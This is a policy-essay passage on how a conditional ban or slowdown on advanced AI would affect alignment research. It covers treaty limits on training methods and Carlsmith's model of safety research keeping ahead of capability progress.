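Alignment research matters much more under a conditional ban, because it determines when the ban can end. Two of the four conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending a ban are about alignment research, and so is the scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. There is also much less reason to worry that the research speeds up AI, because while governments enforce the ban, a discovery can bring AGI sooner only by helping to show that it is safe to build.

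But the ban could make that hard to show, because researchers would have to prove that their methods work on superintelligence without building it, or even training a model much beyond the current ones. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless for this reason. The models of late 2026 are far better to study, and the draft treaty would let people keep using them. Even so, experts might never agree that evidence from those models was enough, and a ban meant to be conditional would then last forever, though no one had chosen a permanent one.

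The ban could also restrict some alignment research directly. Under the treaty, developers who trained medium-sized models could use only approved methods. RLHF was once a new training method with obvious commercial uses, so inspectors would have had to decide whether it was safety research or a forbidden advance. Interpretability would also be a difficult case if it helped people build more efficient models. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but someone would still have to make such decisions regularly.

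If companies slow down rather than stop, alignment research is the main use of the time they gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Safety research raises the level of capability that developers can handle safely, while other research raises the level they have actually reached. Developers are safe as long as the first level stays above the second, and they use tests to measure the gap. If a race doubles the speed of AI progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI models. Slowing down gives them that time back. It also makes the tests worth running, because finding that a model is unsafe does little good if nobody can stop its release.
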